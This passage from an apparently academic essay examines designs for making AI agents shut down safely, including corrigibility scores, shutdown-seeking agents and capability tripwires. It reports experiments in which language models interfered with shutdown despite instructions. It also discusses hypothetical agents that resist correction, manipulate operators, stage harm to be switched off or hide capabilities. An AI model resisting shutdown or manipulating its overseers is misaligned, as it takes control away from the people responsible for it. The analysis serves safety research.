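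Benavoli and colleagues recognise this problem for other rules. Driving always carries some risk of killing a person, so a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else may refuse to fetch coffee by car. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot stands by to take over from an autopilot. A standby pilot makes it safer for the system to stop, but the agent may still be uncertain whether every subagent will stop with it.

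Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a workshop paper from 2026, keeps the weights finite by putting an upper limit on the task reward. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores. In descending order of weight, they reward it for:

1. waiting for human approval, instead of acting without it or switching itself off;
2. leaving the off-switch as likely to work as it would otherwise be;
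3. making only true statements;
4. having little impact, measured by a version of attainable utility preservation;
5. doing its task, with a score between $-B$ and $B$.

The gaps between the weights have to be large enough that no task reward can outweigh a safety violation. The weight on low impact must be more than $2B/|c_{\min}|$ times the weight on the task, where $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest impact penalty the design has to enforce. If $B$ is 10 and that penalty is 0.5, the ratio must exceed 40. If the penalty is 0.001, it must exceed 20,000. The required ratio grows as the penalty shrinks, just as the required $k$ grows as the chance of failure shrinks.

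Nayebi proves that, in a one-round game, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. The design has no separate $U_S$. When the human replies "off", the rules of the game turn the agent off, so the agent never has to choose how to wind down its work. Nayebi stipulates that any subagent the agent creates inherits its five scores. This guarantees stoppable subagents only if designers can enforce the inheritance, and some subagents, such as a program on a crane's control unit, may not have scores at all.

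Nayebi also gives a result for many rounds, which limits the chance of a violation when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly. Its conditions are much harder to meet than they look. Each safety margin must exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5),$$

where the $\alpha$s are the weights and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The margin for low impact can't be larger than $\alpha_4$, and the sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$, because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below $1/9$, so that a reward two steps away counts for less than 1/81 of an immediate one. With such a low $\gamma$, the limit on violations over ten rounds also multiplies the agent's errors by more than 400 million. The theorem gives little assurance about an agent that plans ahead.

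### Whether an agent may cause a request

All these designs try to keep the agent from causing or preventing a button press. Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem rules out both, whereas Thorstad's allows an agent to cause a shutdown request.

Soares and colleagues worry that an agent might do harm in order to be shut down. But an agent can also cause someone to press the button by giving an honest warning. Suppose the site agent discovers an error in its load calculations and tells the manager, who then presses the button. Few people would want a shutdown function that discouraged the agent from reporting the error.

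Utility indifference and causal indifference slightly discourage the warning. If a warning costs 0.01 of task utility, an agent built with either method stays silent, because it gains nothing from the press that follows. Raising $c_{\text{high}}$ would make a warning worthwhile, but it would also reward a false alarm or a staged accident, since these lead to a press too. Nayebi's truthfulness score penalises the false alarm but doesn't reward the warning, because an agent that says nothing gets the full score.

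Vigilance, as Carey and Everitt define it, comes closer to what people want. An agent that ensures vigilance must make sure the human requests a shutdown when continuing would be worse, so it must sometimes cause the request. It has no such duty when continuing would be better. The definition doesn't restrict how the agent does this, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the agent might manipulate the human into being vigilant, as long as other benefits make up for the harm. Adding a rule against deception would permit honest warnings and exclude false alarms, but the designer would still need to know when continuing is worse.

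Thorstad also questions whether an agent would want to prevent a shutdown once people have asked for one. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to stay on until a request gives it evidence that something is wrong. Suppose it expects a utility of 10 from continuing but, after a request, believes there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. Continuing is now worth $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 1{,}000 = -40.5$, so it would rather be off.

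This works if the agent cares about the same catastrophes as the people making the request and draws the right conclusions from what they say. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that tries to satisfy a human's unknown preferences and believes it knows how the human's statements distort them. If its model of the human is wrong, its attempt to correct the distortion leaves the human with an expected utility of −2/3, whereas leaving the human alone and following their instructions would have produced 2/3.

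An agent with the wrong goal may understand a request to shut down and still resist it. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing their dissatisfaction. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction. When the programmers try to turn it off, it correctly predicts that a shutdown would stop it from drugging people, so it has a reason to stay on.

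## Agents whose main goal is to be shut down

In the designs considered so far, an agent pursues $U_N$ until the button is pressed, then pursues $U_S$. Goldstein and Robinson, and later Conitzer, propose agents that want to be shut down from the start and do useful work because they can't reach the off switch. Such an agent pursues $U_S$ the whole time it is working, so a mistake in $U_S$ can affect everything it does.

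### Working for access to the switch

Goldstein and Robinson give an agent the single final goal of being shut down and put it in what they call an unfriendly environment, where a barrier prevents shutdown. The operators remove the barrier once the agent has done enough useful work. For example, the site agent might build a house only because the manager will then unlock its off-button.

Designers can also use the barrier to detect dangerous capabilities. If they worry that an agent will learn to hack, they can put the button behind a digital lock that only a skilled hacker could open. An agent without this skill has to earn its shutdown. If it acquires the skill, it opens the lock and switches itself off, which alerts its operators to the new capability. To detect disobedience, Goldstein and Robinson suggest ordering the agent not to shut down, so that it can reach its goal only by disobeying.

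The goal of being shut down seems to give an agent a reason to develop the skills its designers fear. Goldstein and Robinson reply that these skills help with most goals, so other agents would have about as much reason to develop them. They add that a shutdown-seeking agent would use the skills only to shut itself down. They also want ordinary work to be the easiest route to shutdown, and any other route to require a large leap in ability.

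In an earlier draft, Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving the agent the goal "shut down if you can". They interpret this as "either do not develop the dangerous capability, or shut down", so an agent that never learns to hack has already reached its goal. But that agent has no reason to work for access to the button, so the designer would have to give it a second goal to make it useful.

The barrier detects a capability only if the agent really has the shutdown goal. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent can hack and, independently, a 90% chance that training gave it the right goal. If it can hack and has the goal, it shuts down. If it is still running, the chance that it can hack falls to

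$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 0.024.$$

This is reassuring, but an agent that can hack and is still running certainly lacks the goal of being shut down. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that their approach doesn't help much with an agent that imitates a safe one until it is released, or with one whose goals change spontaneously.

### Easier to define than human welfare

Designers often reward something slightly different from what they want. Goldstein and Robinson mention programmers who tried to teach an AI to pick up a simulated ball. It learned to hover its hand in front of the ball, which fooled the people judging it into thinking it had grasped the ball. Human flourishing is much harder to put into words than grasping a ball, so Goldstein and Robinson prefer a goal that designers can state in terms of computing use. The same goal would suit agents that run businesses,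 write code or do research, so designers wouldn't need a new safe goal for each task.

Soares and colleagues are much less confident that anyone can write this goal down, and they call it unrealistic to assume that programmers have a shutdown function. Yudkowsky expresses similar doubt through his omnipotence test.

Shutdown may be easier to define than human flourishing and still be too hard to define safely, so both sides can be right. Goldstein and Robinson say that an AI shutting down is not intrinsically dangerous, because it then stops acting. This is true once the agent is off, but the copies, the hanging load and the machine that prevents restarts all result from what it did beforehand. A utility function that correctly defined human flourishing would already penalize a flooded basement, whereas one that rewards only shutdown needs a separate clause for it.

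A reader of the draft asked what it would mean for a swarm of language-model processes to shut "itself" off. The answer is unclear because one run of the model ends after predicting a single token (a word or part of a word), the program coordinating the runs can continue when no model is running, and the model's weights may exist in many altered versions. One author suggested that an agent that stores its experiences in a written record is off when it stops adding to the record. The reader objected that the agent could keep the same text in working memory and keep running. It would then only appear to be off, as it would if it fed a false reading to a meter that measures its computing.

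The author also expected an agent with human-level intelligence to have its own idea of what counts as itself, and the designer could use that idea to define the goal. The designer would then rely on the agent not to draw the boundary too narrowly or too widely.

### Two enclosures with a switch between them

Conitzer points out that an off-switch operated by people works only if they can tell when an AI has become dangerous and are willing to turn it off. They may misjudge the AI or be tempted to keep a useful system running. He therefore proposes a "safety valve" that responds to the AI's capability as a boiler's valve responds to pressure. The AI's primary goal is to shut itself down, and its secondary goal, if it can't, is to be helpful.

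The AI runs inside two nested enclosures and communicates with people through a restricted channel. The inner enclosure is deliberately weak, so that any AI with a worrying capability can get out and reach a simple, fast and reliable off-switch between the two enclosures. The outer enclosure is as strong as the designers can make it. An AI with modest capabilities stays in the inner enclosure and does its work, while one that becomes too capable gets out and switches itself off before it can get through the outer enclosure.

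The designers have to adjust the inner enclosure to each capability they fear. An AI that can't leave it might still manipulate people through the channel, which Conitzer would take as a sign that the inner enclosure is too strong. He suggests adding puzzles that test how well the AI understands other minds, and having the enclosure open when the AI solves them. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating a real person, so that the AI can reach the switch before it can manipulate anyone. He admits that designers may not get all these judgements exactly right.

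With an ordinary tripwire, people monitor an AI for dangerous thoughts or actions, and an AI that wants to avoid detection has a reason to hide them. Conitzer's AI wants to set off the tripwire, which is an advantage if the shutdown goal is correct.

Conitzer also recommends adding the shutdown goal to other safety methods. Designers would make the secondary task as safe as they could, then add the shutdown goal in case they had failed. He says this could make things worse by switching off a powerful AI that would have been good for people. A badly specified shutdown goal could also do harm more directly, because an AI that would have worked quietly on its task might build helpers or try to prevent a restart.

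### An informal theorem

Conitzer describes an AI by a list of scores, one for each capability. A list is dangerous if it would allow the AI to do something such as break out of the outer enclosure, manipulate people or launch additional AIs. He assumes that for every dangerous list $c$, there is another list $a$ with a lower score for every capability, such that:

- **(a)** an AI with at least the scores in $a$ can get out of the inner enclosure;
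- **(b)** people will at some point test an AI with scores $b$, between $a$ and $c$, and finish evaluating it before they try more powerful ones;
- **(c)** this AI will immediately leave the inner enclosure and press the switch;
- **(d)** people will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

If developers increase capabilities in small steps, an AI whose main goal is to be shut down can alert them before they build a dangerous one. Suppose an AI that scores 8 for hacking and 6 for persuasion would be dangerous, and scores of 5 and 4 are enough to leave the inner enclosure. Before building the dangerous AI, developers test one that scores 6 and 5. It leaves the enclosure and presses its off switch, so they build nothing stronger. But if they go straight from scores of 3 and 3 to 8 and 6, they get no such warning.

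Only assumption (c) is about how shutdown is specified, though it also requires the AI to have learned the goal correctly. Assumptions (b) and (d) are about how people behave, and (b) also depends on whether capabilities advance in small enough steps. Assumption (a) is about the inner enclosure, whose designers have to anticipate every dangerous capability.

If all four assumptions hold, the shutdown function can be much simpler than the one Yudkowsky asks for. The AI that presses the switch comes before any dangerous one, so it can't yet leave the outer enclosure or launch other AIs, though it might build a helper if it could. But if (a) or (b) fails, a dangerous AI may pursue a goal that designers tested only on weaker systems, and any missing clause about subagents or side effects then matters.

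Assumption (c) may not hold for a trained AI. The reader who asked about swarms argued that a general-purpose model rewarded for pressing a button in one simulated world would learn to press it only there. The author replied that language agents can be given the goal in plain English. For these agents, (c) depends on how reliably the model puts an instruction about shutdown ahead of its task.

Experiments with the maths-problem test described earlier give mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish what it saw as its main goal. It stopped resisting once the prompt gave shutdown priority.

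*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains an operator's standing instructions, than when it was in a user's message. An operator would probably put a permanent shutdown goal in the system prompt. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

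These experiments test whether models allow a shutdown, not whether they would seek one. They suggest that ranking shutdown first in a prompt often works, but (c) requires it to work every time.

### Doing harm to provoke a shutdown

An agent will provoke people into pressing the shutdown button if its payoff for shutdown is high enough, and a shutdown-seeking agent values nothing else. It therefore fails the part of Thornley's definition that forbids causing a press. Goldstein and Robinson dismissed the danger in their draft, saying that successful manipulation would not significantly harm people because the agent would only shut itself down. Readers objected that for a hard task, such as automating research, causing a catastrophe might be a much easier way to get shut down than doing the work.

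One reader compared two AIs that threaten to blow up a building, one to get money for a staples factory and the other to be shut down. The first AI risks being switched off, which would end its plans, but the second risks nothing because switching it off to stop the threat gives it what it wants. Another reader suggested that people should commit to shutting the AI down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. The AI would then have less reason to carry out the threat, but it could also avoid all its work by making a threat.

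Goldstein and Robinson take the problem more seriously in their published paper. They divide the objection into two worries, that the agent would be unsafe and that people would shut it down too often for it to be useful. They treat both as reasons to design the environment better. Suppose an agent whose job is to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures so that its operators turn it off. The operators can do so safely, then change the next version's environment so that disturbing pictures are a less effective way to get shut down.

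One such change is a "slow shutdown". If the agent misbehaves, the operators reduce its computing power until it is almost off, which leaves it too little to keep manipulating people or to speed up the shutdown.

Slow shutdown works as a deterrent only if $U_S$ penalises delay. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 for being off, multiplied by 0.9 for each day it has to wait. Being switched off after ten days of honest work is worth $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, while misbehaviour that gets it switched off after one day is worth 0.9. If the operators instead respond with a slow shutdown lasting 30 days, misbehaviour is worth only $0.9^{31} \approx 0.04$, so the agent does the work. The slow shutdown has to last more than nine days in this example, and about a year for a task that takes a year. Without the discount, a slow shutdown doesn't lower the agent's utility, because the agent ends up off either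 way.

The operators also have to keep the agent's computing power above the level that counts as off. If $U_S$ rewards the agent for getting below that level, a slow shutdown that crosses it on the first day gives the agent its reward that day.

Goldstein and Robinson propose a different deterrent in their draft. They distinguish a "happy shutdown", which the agent seeks, from a "sad shutdown", which it tries to avoid and which operators can threaten if it misbehaves. Suppose a happy shutdown is worth 1, staying on is worth 0, and the agent has a 20% chance of completing its task and earning a happy shutdown. A sad shutdown must be worth less than 0.2, or the threat won't deter misbehaviour. It must also be worth more than 0, or the agent will resist being switched off when it misbehaves. This range narrows as the task gets harder.

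The reply that operators can learn from a safe failure depends on the first failure being mild. Disturbing pictures are a mild failure, but the site agent could drop a load on a footpath. Operators may also have many such failures to correct. In a different example, Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that keeps giving patients easy exercises because it gets rewards for them and would get no more after a cure. Its provider could correct this behaviour, but the therapist might then find another intermediate step to repeat.

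Goldstein and Robinson think that critics would have to show that no effective environment is possible, though they leave open whether one is possible for superintelligent agents. But even without proof that none can work, people need evidence that a particular environment works before they put a powerful agent in it. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only to test the development process, then deploying agents with other goals. The deployed agents wouldn't try to provoke a shutdown, but they also wouldn't shut themselves down if they became dangerous.

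### Searching for the switch

An agent that ranks shutdown first might spend all its time looking for a way to reach the off switch. Conitzer thinks designers can set things up so that the agent's best decision is to give up after a short search and do its assigned task, at least for a long time. AI companies have a commercial reason to build systems that make such decisions well.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it can reach the switch at all and, if it can, that each hour of searching has a 50% chance of finding the way. After $n$ failed hours, the chance that the next hour succeeds is

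$$\frac{1}{2(1+2^n)}.$$

If reaching the switch is worth 1,000 times as much as an hour's work, the agent searches for nine hours and then starts work. If it is worth a million times as much, the agent searches for 19 hours. But if the agent puts shutdown strictly above its task, any chance of success is worth more than any amount of work, so it never stops searching. The shutdown goal therefore needs a finite weight that is still large enough for the agent to press the switch when it can.

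The agent may also find the switch at a bad time. Conitzer imagines a powerful AI that has not yet managed to shut itself down and helps with so many things that people have become extremely dependent on it. Then it finds a way, and everything it was doing stops. People could go back to slightly weaker AIs if the sudden stop hadn't done too much damage. But if a widely publicised discovery had shown the AI how to reach the switch, the weaker ones might shut down too.

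Conitzer's remedy is to use puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves. These would also shorten the search, because an agent that failed early could conclude that further attempts were probably useless. However, designers may be unable to find such a puzzle for every capability they fear.

### Starting again with stronger barriers

When a useful AI shuts itself off, its operators have an incentive to restart it and make the off-switch harder to reach. Conitzer worries that developers might compete to take bigger risks, strengthening the inner enclosure after each shutdown until an AI can do dangerous things without ever having reached its switch. Even if they study each shutdown and address its cause, he expects an unanticipated capability to cause trouble eventually. He notes that other safety methods have a similar weakness if they rely on people to shut an AI down when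 something worries them.

This conflicts with Goldstein and Robinson's reply about safe failures, which depends on operators trying again. Some retries are reasonable, for example if a harmless agent shut down because somebody left its button unlocked. But each attempt carries a risk. If every version has a 2% chance of doing serious harm before it stops, there is about a 33% chance that at least one of 20 versions will do so.

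Repeated attempts can also select for agents that don't want to shut down. The reader who asked about swarms argued that this effect would be strong. An agent that has lost its shutdown goal keeps working, so its operators may keep it and discard the versions that switched themselves off.

Correcting a running agent may also be difficult. Goldstein and Robinson concede that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist attempts to remove its goal, because losing the goal would make it less likely to shut down. They consider the agent safe anyway, since it still lets people shut it down. This is a reasonable answer if the goal is correct. But if the agent has learned to value pressing a disconnected button, people need to change its goal, and it has a reason to stop them.

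### Fast and quiet

Conitzer wants his AI to shut down quickly and gracefully, which requires most of the clauses that a shutdown function needs after an ordinary press. He hopes research on limiting side effects will help ensure that the AI presses the switch and does nothing else. His AI works through a restricted channel, but when it stops, people may still be running software it wrote for them. Goldstein and Robinson's agent needs the shutdown clauses even more, because it may do months of work in the world to earn its shutdown.

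Both proposals also assume that operators will study a shutdown and perhaps try again, so they need the version of $U_S$ that doesn't count an authorised restart as a failure.

A fast shutdown can be disruptive. Carey and Everitt's electricity system, for instance, might need half a day to hand over control. With the discount of 0.9 a day that made slow shutdown work, this delay reduces the agent's utility by about 5%, so the agent will skip the handover unless $U_S$ penalises the resulting blackout by more than that.
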